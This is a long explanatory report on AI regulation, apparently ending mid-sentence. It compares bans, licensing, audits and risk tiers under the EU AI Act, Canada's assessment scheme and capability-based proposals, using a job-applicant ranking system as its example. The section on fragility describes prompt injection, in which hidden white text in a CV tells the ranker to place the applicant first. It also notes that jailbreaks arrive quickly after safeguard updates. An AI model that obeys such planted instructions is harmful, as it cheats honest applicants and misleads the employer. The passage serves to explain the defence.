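# Banning kinds of AI system or regulating how they are used, tested and audited

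## What a ban, an approval rule and an audit rule each do

Governments have a few legal tools for dealing with a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system that worries them. A ban, or prohibition, forbids people to make, sell or use the system, whatever safeguards it has, unless an exception applies. An approval rule allows the system onto the market if it meets stated requirements and keeps meeting them. An audit rule lets the system stay in use but requires someone to examine it, or the organisation running it, against written criteria. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. News reports call all of these "AI legislation", although a law that keeps a product off the market is very different from one that requires its seller to fill in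 a form.

Software that ranks job applicants is a useful running example because several governments already regulate it. In this example, an employer gets 2,000 applications for one job. The software ranks them, and a recruiter looks at the top 50 while the other 1,950 applicants hear nothing.

### The model, the system and the use

The model inside the ranker is only one part of it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and standards documents, and found that many of them do not clearly distinguish models from systems. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture needed to run them. The system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that ties the parts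 together. It includes the vendor's standing instructions to the model and any database the model uses to look things up.

For example, a laboratory trains a language model. A software vendor writes instructions telling the model to score CVs, adds an upload page, and sells the resulting system as a ranker. An employer who selects people for interview by their scores is putting the system to one use. The same employer could put it to another use, without changing the software, by entering staff records and selecting people for redundancy by their scores.

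The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, gives these parties legal names. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The laboratory is therefore the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the system, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds and uses its own ranker is both provider and deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six such roles and maps how one turns into another.

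These labels matter because a remedy aimed at one layer can miss another. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind GPT-3.5, the model then powering it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not address. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model because it found that the app's own components had drawn out the behaviour. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued in its defence to regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because of differences in privacy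 law.

### Six instruments and their burdens of proof

The table runs from the most severe instrument to the least. Individual statutes shift these burdens around, so it shows the usual arrangement.

| Instrument | Who must show what | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The authority must show that the ranker fits the forbidden description | Once someone sells or uses it | The ranker is illegal but stays in use |
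| Licensing | The vendor must satisfy a public authority that the ranker meets the criteria | Before sale | The ranker stays off the market |
| Self-certified conformity | The vendor must document that the ranker meets legal requirements | Before sale | An idle vendor may not sell; an idle authority leaves the ranker on sale on the vendor's word |
| Audit during use | An auditor must find whether the ranker, or the employer, meets the criteria | At intervals during use | The ranker runs on unexamined |
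| Disclosure | The vendor or employer must report stated facts, good or bad | Before or during use | The ranker runs on and outsiders know little about it |
| Liability | A rejected applicant must usually show harm, fault and a causal link | After the harm | The applicant bears the loss |

A ban applies no matter how well a system works. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that reads anxiety from an applicant's face in a video interview. Article 5 of the AI Act, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Any dispute would be about whether the ban covers the feature, rather than how accurate it is. That depends on whether a job interview counts as the workplace (presumably it does) and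 whether the feature really infers an emotion. Somebody still has to find the feature and bring the case. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that an unenforceable rule may be worse than no rule, since it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only the firms that comply.

Licensing is the only instrument here that keeps a product off the market until an authority approves it. That is its appeal, but it also means the authority has to be ready. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could run disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing regimes. The accompanying Stanford HAI brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, lists what licensing needs first: a dedicated agency, and clear eligibility criteria or standards for tests before sale. Those would take months, if not years, to set up, and the cost of applying could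 push out smaller firms. The agency would also want the ranker to be fair, but it would have no criterion for licensing it until it chose among at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another.

With self-certified conformity, the vendor can start selling without waiting for an official. The EU version is the conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks a "high-risk" system against the Act's requirements before sale. Employment is on the high-risk list, and Park (2023) lists the requirements in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These do not bind the vendor yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus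 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes AI used in employment among those systems. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. A ranker on sale in Europe in December 2026 is therefore subject to the ban on inferring emotions but not yet to the accuracy requirements.

An audit rule has the system examined during use rather than before it. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) defines auditing as a structured process that checks an entity's past or present behaviour for consistency with principles, regulations and norms. The entity can be a technical system or an organisation. For example, an auditor could find that the ranker scores women and men alike, but that the recruiters ignore it whenever they dislike the result.

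A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes evaluating AI systems continuously in real conditions, because a test before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and context, including tools that do not exist yet. This argument is strong for AI agents, which use outside software to carry out open-ended tasks. It is weaker for a ranker, which has one job and fairly predictable inputs, so a vendor can test much of what matters in advance. A ranker's inputs can still change after release, however, because applicants write differently once they know software is reading.

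A disclosure rule requires even less of a company, which can comply by reporting that its product is mediocre. The aim is for other people to act on the information. The AI Disclosures Project (2025) takes securities law as its model. After the 1929 crash, the US Congress made companies report material risks, and auditors, banks and journalists have used those reports to keep most firms honest. The comparison holds only if companies have to disclose the right information. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studied the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems and found that it describes tools, developers, technical capabilities and efficiency, but leaves out the human side, such as how much discretion officials keep. A similar entry for a system that ranks job applicants would name the vendor but omit how often recruiters overrule the ranking.

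Liability applies only after harm has occurred, though the threat of a lawsuit also deters a company that expects to pay. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that victims bear the losses first, and that people whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit may never recover anything. The 1,950 silent rejections fit that description well. An applicant who sues then has to pick a defendant. Tort lawyers would place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, but reasonable people will disagree about whether that was the laboratory, the vendor or the employer. A California statute stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

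### Drawing the category

A ban, an approval rule and an audit rule must each define what they cover. Lawmakers can define this by technique, capability, purpose or effect on people, and the ranker falls outside each kind of definition for a different reason.

A rule might target a technique, such as "neural networks that process job applications". That rule would cover a neural-network spelling checker run on applications, but not a hand-written points table that a vendor substituted for the network, even if the table had the same bias. Drawing on the literature on legal drafting, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend definitions that describe what a system does rather than how it does it.

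A rule based on capability can cover too many systems, even though capability sounds more relevant because it is closer to the danger. Any capable language model can rank CVs if asked, so a rule on systems *able* to rank applicants would cover nearly all of them. A crude keyword filter has hardly any capability, yet it can still reject hundreds of good candidates. Most abilities can also be used for good or harm. A model that discusses virology in detail might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, depending on who is asking.

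The EU classifies AI systems mainly by purpose. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Inspectors can check these documents, but the provider writes them and so can influence how its system is classified. For example, a vendor can market a "document sorting tool" and leave employers to find other uses for it. To address this, the Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the stated purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. A category as broad as employment also includes trivial software, so the Act exempts a system on the high-risk list from that label if it poses no significant risk of harm.

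The remaining option is to regulate effects, which are what most people care about. The British government took this approach in a 2023 white paper that Park quotes, refusing to assign risk levels to "entire sectors or technologies" and promising to regulate by likely outcomes. But a vendor told not to sell rankers that disadvantage older applicants may not know whether its product does so until it has ranked thousands of people. A rule on effects therefore tends to come too late for the first of them, and a cautious vendor may withdraw a harmless product. Park proposes a compromise that sorts AI by task and by how the task affects people. A ranker would fit best under "allocative" AI, where the goals are fairness and explainability, and would not face the safety rules that Park reserves for autonomous machines.

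### Bans that leave the technology legal

Most of the laws that people call AI bans forbid uses of AI, because they are written mainly in terms of purpose and effect. Article 5 of the Act, for example, is headed "Prohibited AI practices". Software that infers emotions remains legal in Europe for purposes such as market research, but it is illegal to sell it for workplaces or use it there. The Act also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except for three purposes, which include searching for missing persons and preventing terrorist attacks. These exceptions normally require prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The clause does not forbid anyone to build or sell the cameras and the software. The 2026 clause on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent is the closest to a product ban, because it covers some systems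 based on how their makers designed them.

Almost all research is exempt. The text in Osborne Clarke's copy exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 5 would not apply to a laboratory that built an emotion-reading ranker, tested it on actors and published the results.

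American examples are similar. *Mapping AI Policy* lists, under "outright bans", the cities that stopped their police using facial recognition, the US Space Force's temporary ban on generative AI, and the Illinois ban on AI therapy chatbots. A private company in one of those cities can generally still use facial recognition, and the language model that might have powered an Illinois therapy bot can still be sold for other uses. A Tennessee bill, by contrast, targets the technology itself. It would make it a felony to train a language model to comfort people, even just by chatting freely with them, and on a plain reading that could cover most general chatbots.

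### Rules on models or rules on uses

The main dispute in this field is whether lawmakers *should* go beyond regulating how AI is used and regulate the model itself. In a co-authored paper, Ball (2025) treats this question as central to policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Some arguments for regulating how AI is used compare it with earlier technologies. Perault (2025) writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that no single law governs how people build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable for it. John deVadoss has also argued for rules on use, in IEEE Spectrum. Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a calculator, who cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. He says that if the law made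 such creators liable for that harm, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools.

This seems right for the ranker. The employer and the vendor together know the vendor's instructions, the vacancy and the applicants, while the laboratory knows none of these. A regulator can set a maximum error rate for hiring software and check it against real decisions, often through an agency that already polices discrimination at work.

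One objection to regulating uses is that a general-purpose model has no single use to regulate. Jeremie Harris told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that no one can count the applications of a system like ChatGPT, and that chasing them one at a time is a losing game of whac-a-mole. He said that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", but limited this point to the more extreme ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in a passage from Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He argues that rules on use require someone to check everybody's use of everything and end in universal surveillance, whereas the manufacturer can handle a rule on the technology and leave users free. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter, called this a serious misunderstanding.

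That disagreement depends largely on who the user is. Employers are identifiable, they keep records, and labour inspectors already visit them, so checking how they use a ranker involves no new surveillance of private life. Checking what an anonymous person does at home with a downloaded model would involve such surveillance. *Mapping AI Policy* makes a similar distinction. Rules on applications and users work well when the courts can reach the defendant, and controls further up the supply chain, on chips and computing power, become more valuable when the culprit is foreign or anonymous. But those controls don't distinguish between uses, so a restriction on chips slows medical research as much as weapons work.

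Advocates of use rules have a harder time answering the objection that a model can cause harm before it is deployed. If a company trains a powerful model and runs it only on its own machines, someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage during a test, all before there is a customer whose use the law could govern. The EU has rules for models as well as for systems and practices, but they don't cover much of this period. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, a model provider's obligations begin when the model goes on the market. They do not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and affects nobody's rights. The recital also says that models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, should always be subject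 to the relevant obligations, which is hard to reconcile with obligations that begin only when a model goes on the market.

Rules on models can also fail to stop the conduct they are meant to address. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) looks at the American response to Chinese AI developers. Much of the debate was about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the government said the conduct at issue was fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, and restricting open weights would have stopped neither.

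Ball and his co-author conclude that rules on models and rules on uses may both fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier development. In a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, they propose regulating the large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products also change faster than product rules can. Regulators could then supervise a laboratory's conduct during training without having to define a dangerous model. The proposal is not meant as the only way to regulate AI, and it excludes narrow systems that perform specific tasks, so the vendor's ranker would still need its own rules.

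## Sorting systems into risk tiers

There are too many AI systems for an authority to study each one and write separate rules for it. Governments therefore sort them into risk tiers. Systems in the same tier carry the same legal duties because lawmakers judge their risks to be similar. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the dominant strategy in many parts of the world and sums it up as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules".

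A tiering scheme involves several choices, some of them political. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, takes a list of them from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator has to define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, put it in a category, and assign rules and staff to that category. The tier given to the software that ranks job applicants depends mostly on the first choice. Counting lost chances of work, as well as injury and death, will move it from the bottom tier to a much higher one.

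The EU legislature did most of the sorting in advance by listing uses, while Canadian government departments score their own systems with a questionnaire. A system can later change tier if someone alters it or puts it to a new use, or if the law changes.

### The EU AI Act as a decision procedure

*The Brussels Sphinx’s Riddle. What is a high-risk AI System?* (Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025) states the Act's test for a high-risk system as a single question of more than 80 words. The test is easier to follow as a series of steps.

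1. **Article 5.** If the system or its use matches a banned practice, it is illegal and the procedure ends.
2. **Article 6(1) and Annex I.** The system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. The product must also be one that legally needs a check by an outside body.
3. **Article 6(2) and Annex III.** The system is also high-risk if its intended use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.
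4. **Article 6(3).** A system on the Annex III list escapes the label if it poses no significant risk of harm. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption.
5. **Article 50.** Transparency duties apply to certain systems, whatever the earlier steps produced.

The ranker passes the first step as long as it is not built to read applicants' emotions, and the second step does not apply to it. It falls under the third, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

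The vendor might then claim the exemption in Article 6(3), which describes four kinds of work that can qualify: doing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, spotting departures from past decisions without replacing human review, and preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make. A tool that finds duplicate applications among the 2,000 would probably qualify under the first. The vendor of the ranker could argue that it only prepares for the recruiter's assessment, but this argument fails because the ranker profiles applicants and the exemption excludes profiling. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work.

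A provider that relies on the exemption decides for itself that its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system, and an authority can overrule the decision later. So step 4 is the only step where anyone assesses the risk of the particular product, and the provider making that assessment has a commercial interest in the result.

None of these steps uses a numerical threshold, so the ranker is high-risk whether it handles 20 applications or 2,000, and whether it misjudges one applicant in a hundred or one in five. A change of purpose, however, can change a system's tier. If an employer buys the "document sorting tool" from the previous section and starts ranking applicants with it, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access,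 unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its tool into a high-risk system, an exclusion that many vendors will probably write into their contracts.

The transparency duties are sometimes treated as a separate tier, "limited risk", between high and minimal. Providers must, for instance, tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and mark synthetic images and text. But these duties can also apply to a high-risk system. If the vendor adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, it has to meet both sets of duties. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves limited risk out of its account of the Act, citing legal scholars who argue that it is not a distinct level.

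### What counts as a safety component

Step 2 depends on the definition of "safety component", which lawmakers changed in 2026. The old definition covered components that fulfil a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not say what a safety function was. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it by the provider's intended purpose for the component, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also excludes systems used *only* for convenience, efficiency, user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety.

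A lift might contain two AI systems. One watches the doors and stops them closing on a passenger, which makes it a safety component. The other predicts which floors will be busy in order to shorten the wait, and the new text excludes it. However, the next paragraph of the amendment brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the prediction software is still a safety component if a fault in it could send the lift off with its doors open. The amendment therefore helps most with the harmless cases. For the doubtful ones, an engineer still has to work out what would happen if the system failed.

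The European Union also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already covered cars and aircraft, where the high-risk label brings few direct duties under the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Two high-risk systems can therefore be subject to different rules.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The duties for all Annex III systems, including the ranker, start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028. The classification rules themselves are also postponed, so no ranker is legally high-risk yet.

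Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply, so standards are the practical route for most firms. According to a timeline on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

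The amended Article 111 also exempts a ranker that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 from the high-risk rules, unless its design changes significantly after that date. A ranker intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even though most products in this field need regular updates.

The official guidance on classification is also late. The law required it by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). On 19 May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year,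 and there was no sign of it by late November. Even the final text will not settle arguments. According to the general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

A classification can also create duties for deployers. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies, will have to assess how an Annex III system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A government department that bought the ranker would have to fill it in, but an ordinary private employer generally would not.

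### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has a separate test for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (text fragments) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while using 20 trillion tokens raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

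The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. None of this changes the tier of an application built on the model, so a ranker is still a high-risk use when it runs on a small model, and a recipe app does not become high-risk by running on a model above the threshold.

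Ebers objects to the threshold, arguing that risk also depends on a model's architecture, the quality of its training and where people use it, and that smaller models can be just as risky as larger ones. Ebers also objects that the figure was a political bargain, in which France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

The first two objections show that compute is a poor measure of danger, which few of its defenders would deny. Its advantage is that a company can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept it as an imperfect early measure. They note that the link between compute and capability changes as algorithms improve, and conclude that a model's compute should be able to move it into a higher tier but never exempt it from one.

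### Canada's points score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal bodies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has about a hundred questions. The directive does not bind private employers, so the example here changes to a federal department that wants to use the ranker for its own recruitment.

Some questions earn points for risk, such as how much a decision affects people's rights and whether anyone can reverse it. The total, as a share of the maximum, is the raw impact score. Other questions earn points for safeguards, such as consultation, checks on data quality and a route of appeal. Under the scoring rules that applied in 2025, the safeguards count in one way only. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result gives the level:

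| Final score | Level | Can the system decide without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I, little or no impact | Yes |
| 26–50% | II, moderate | Yes |
| 51–75% | III, high | No, a person must make the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV, very high | No, a person must make the final decision |

Suppose the department's answers give the ranker a raw score of 56%. This figure is invented, but a system that affects people's livelihoods and uses their personal data could plausibly get such a score. If the department earns 79% of the mitigation points, the score stays at 56% and the ranker is at Level III. If it earns 80%, the score becomes 0.85 × 56 = 47.6%, and the ranker drops to Level II.

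That one percentage point matters because Level III requires a person to make the final decision on the 1,950 applicants outside the top 50, while Level II lets the software reject them with no human involvement. The deduction can lower a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between 51% and about 59%, so a department in that range has an obvious reason to find one more safeguard. That may be good if the safeguard is real. But the mitigation questions are mostly about whether a process exists, rather than how often the ranker ranks an applicant wrongly, so a department with good paperwork can earn the points even if its ranker is bad.

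The Canadian scheme has two advantages over the European one. It takes account of the details of a project, so the same software can be assigned different risk levels in different departments. Departments also have to publish their completed assessments, so an outsider who doubts an answer can at least see it. They have to redo the assessment when a system's function or scope changes.

### Tiers based on capability

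Both of those schemes start from what a system is used for. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, instead starts from its capabilities in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He counts how many of three properties are strong in a system: autonomy (carrying out long, complex tasks without much supervision), generality (handling a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for) and intelligence (performing at the level of human experts).

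| Tier | Trigger | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None strong | None |
| 1 | One strong | Possibly an approved safety case before release, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two strong | Registration before training; approved safety case and independent audits before release |
| 3 | All three strong | Advance approval of the training plan; a much stricter safety case before release |
| 4 | Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until there is an international agreement to lift the cap |

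A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Tier 3 is meant for artificial general intelligence. Aguirre argues that each property is manageable without the others. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but can only drive. A system with all three properties could pursue goals across many fields, faster than its supervisors could follow. The leading general-purpose agents of 2026 would probably count as strong in all three, which would put them in this tier.

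The ranker would be in Tier 0 of Aguirre's scheme, or in Tier 1 if it judges CVs as well as an expert recruiter. The language model inside it might be in Tier 2. Europe's law classes the ranker among the riskier products a company can sell, while Aguirre's scheme barely covers it. I don't think either is mistaken, because his scheme is meant to identify systems that could cause a catastrophe or escape control, not those that could discriminate at work.

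Counting strong properties can also put a dangerous tool in a low tier. A tool that designs viruses but has no autonomy or general ability is strong in only one property, so it falls in Tier 1, where Aguirre makes the requirements depend on risk and use. Toh and Jain avoid this by scoring capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose separately and using the highest score to set the tier. Under their rule, biological design counts as a high-consequence field, and a tool offered for operational work in it goes in the top tier. However, one mistaken score is enough to put a harmless system there too. They would have an independent body define the tiers, because developers who assign their own tiers lack outside verification and because statutory thresholds are slow and coarse.

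The four schemes combine their information differently, and the ranker ends up almost everywhere:

| Scheme | What sets the tier | The ranker's tier |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intended use appears on a list | High-risk |
| Canada's assessment | Total points, less any deduction | Level II or III of four |
| Aguirre | Number of strong properties | Lowest or second-lowest of five |
| Toh and Jain | Highest score on any axis | Probably the middle of three, with other business automation |

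### When tiers put risks in the wrong order

Risk tiers are useful only if the systems in a higher tier are riskier than those in a lower one. A very common way to sort risks is the risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that this method can completely fail to rate larger risks above smaller ones.

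In the simplest version, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. A risk rates "high" if it is high on both scales, "medium" if it is high on one, and "low" if it is low on both. The following systems use Cox's set-up, in which probability and severity always add up to 0.75. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity.

| System | Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected harm |
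|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

System C gets the lowest rating but has more than twice the expected harm of the others. Along that whole line, every "medium" risk has an expected harm below 0.125, and every "low" risk has one between 0.125 and about 0.141, so a regulator who inspected the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random.

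The reversal happens because severe harms are rare and common harms are mild in this example, which is not unusual in AI. A points total would not help much either, since A, B and C would all score 0.75.

Expected harm is arguably the wrong measure. Many people would rather prevent a rare disaster than a frequent nuisance with the same expected harm, and Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity first. Putting severity first would justify placing B above C, but it makes A's rating even harder to justify, because A is the mildest of the three and still outranks C.

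Cox's result matters for the risk assessments that the AI Act requires after tiers are assigned. It does not refute the Act's list, because the Act does not use a matrix to assign tiers. The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for combining the two, so a provider can choose a grid and where its lines go. Fry raises the deeper problem that nobody can calculate the probability at all for some AI technologies, and entering a number would only hide this.

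### Fixed lists and their critics

Ebers supports tiering but argues that the AI Act does it badly. (CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the paper.) Ebers mainly objects that the Act counts a system's risks and ignores its benefits. EU law on medical devices, by contrast, lets a manufacturer show that a benefit outweighs a risk. An opaque diagnostic system that is much more accurate than a transparent one could pass that test, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows benefits to be weighed against risks in the same way.

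Gasiola and colleagues argue that lawmakers did weigh purposes against harms when they drew the tiers, citing the medical and safety exception to the ban on inferring emotions at work. They seem right about the drafting, but a vendor that can show its applicant-ranking system is fairer than the recruiters it replaces still cannot use that evidence to move the system out of the high-risk tier.

Ebers also objects that the list is closed and rests on little evidence. It covers trivial tools in listed sectors, whose providers must then prove that the tools are harmless, but omits some care robots and health apps that do not count as medical devices. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce when it made its proposal, and Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

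Defenders of a fixed list usually reply that it gives legal certainty, which Fry includes among the Act's official objectives. A vendor can look up recruitment in Annex III years before launch and budget for the duties. Under case-by-case assessment, it would have to build the ranker first and then argue over its classification. A list is also harder to game. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who control how risk is calculated choose a method that puts their product in a lower tier. The Canadian ranker at 79% shows how tempting this could be.

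In 2023 the appliedAI Institute in Germany tried to use the draft Act to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. The study predates the final text and the draft guidelines, so the unclear share may be lower today. Still, a list that leaves 40% of systems unclassified gives certainty mainly in obvious cases like the ranker. Treating every doubtful system as high-risk would be burdensome, as Bertolini and colleagues point out, because the duties last for the system's whole life and competitors may not have to meet them.

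If the list of uses in Annex III is wrong, Article 7 lets the Commission add, change or remove entries after considering factors such as whether a use has already caused harm, how far people depend on the output and whether anyone can reverse it. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object. Evidence for these corrections should come partly from the serious incidents that providers of high-risk systems must report, but no provider will legally fall into that category until December 2027.

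## Measuring how fragile a system is

An authority can put the ranker in a risk tier without knowing how often it goes wrong. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but it sets no figure for either. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds the same gap in American and Chinese rules. Regulators ask for acceptable risk without saying how much is acceptable or how to measure it. Whether it can be measured depends on which changes the system must withstand and how rare its failures must be.

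### Random disturbance, new conditions and attack

Suppose the ranker places an applicant 30th out of 2,000, and the recruiter reads the top 50. If the applicant mistypes a word or the upload page garbles a line, she drops to 70th. The error counts as a random disturbance because nobody chose it to fool the software. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) gives the example of scratches on a camera lens.

The ranker can also fail on a flawless CV. If the employer opens an office in another country, applicants there may have degrees and job titles that rarely appear in the model's training data. Engineers call such inputs "out-of-distribution".

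People can also attack the system deliberately. An applicant ranked 400th could add a line of white text on a white background to his CV, telling the software to rank him first. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the language model inside the ranker processes it with the rest of the CV and may follow it. This is called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the system reads.

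A system can pass a test for random disturbance and still be easy to attack. Levy and Katz use two definitions of robustness for an input x₀ and a maximum disturbance ε. Under the strict definition, a network is robust at x₀ if *every* input within ε of it gets the same label. Under the probabilistic definition, the robustness score is roughly the *share* of inputs within ε, drawn at random, that keep the label. If one small alteration in a billion would move a CV to first place, a system that ranks CVs would score 99.9999999%, and an honest applicant's typos would almost never produce that alteration. But an attacker can search for it with software, only has to find it once, and can then sell it to other applicants.

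A mathematical proof of the strict version would cover both random errors and attacks that stay within ε. Hidden instructions usually exceed ε because they add whole sentences. Such proofs are also not feasible for modern language models. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, the simple units that make up a network.

Defending a system against attack does little to help it handle unfamiliar conditions. A vendor could stop the white-text trick by deleting all invisible text before the model processes a CV, but the ranker would be just as likely to misjudge a foreign degree. Similarly, testing the ranker on honest CVs from thirty countries doesn't show how it handles dishonest ones.

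Test results also go out of date. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a conference paper on long-term AI safety, argue that one-off robustness tests turn a system into a fixed target while attackers and conditions keep changing. They note that new "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, often appear within days of a safeguard update. They also adapt a theorem about an agent that plans with a distorted picture of the world. In any environment with at least three states and two time steps, some possible distortion makes the plan that looks best disastrous in reality. Jin and Lee conclude that such disasters are inevitable in complex systems. That seems too strong, because the theorem shows only that a bad distortion exists, not how often real systems have one. Their advice to keep stress-testing after release doesn't depend on that conclusion.

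### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for random disturbance only. It does not cover attacks, out-of-distribution inputs or fairness.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. For the ranker, it might decide that changing up to three characters in a CV may move no more than one CV in a thousand into or out of the top 50. Neither choice has an engineering answer. Levy and Perl compare the failure rate to a speed limit, which a society sets while accepting that some accidents will still happen. They want the authority to publish both figures before anyone runs a test, which would stop a developer from choosing a threshold that its product already meets.

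In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate by sampling, and an outside body can repeat the test. The basic method is RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which works on one input at a time:

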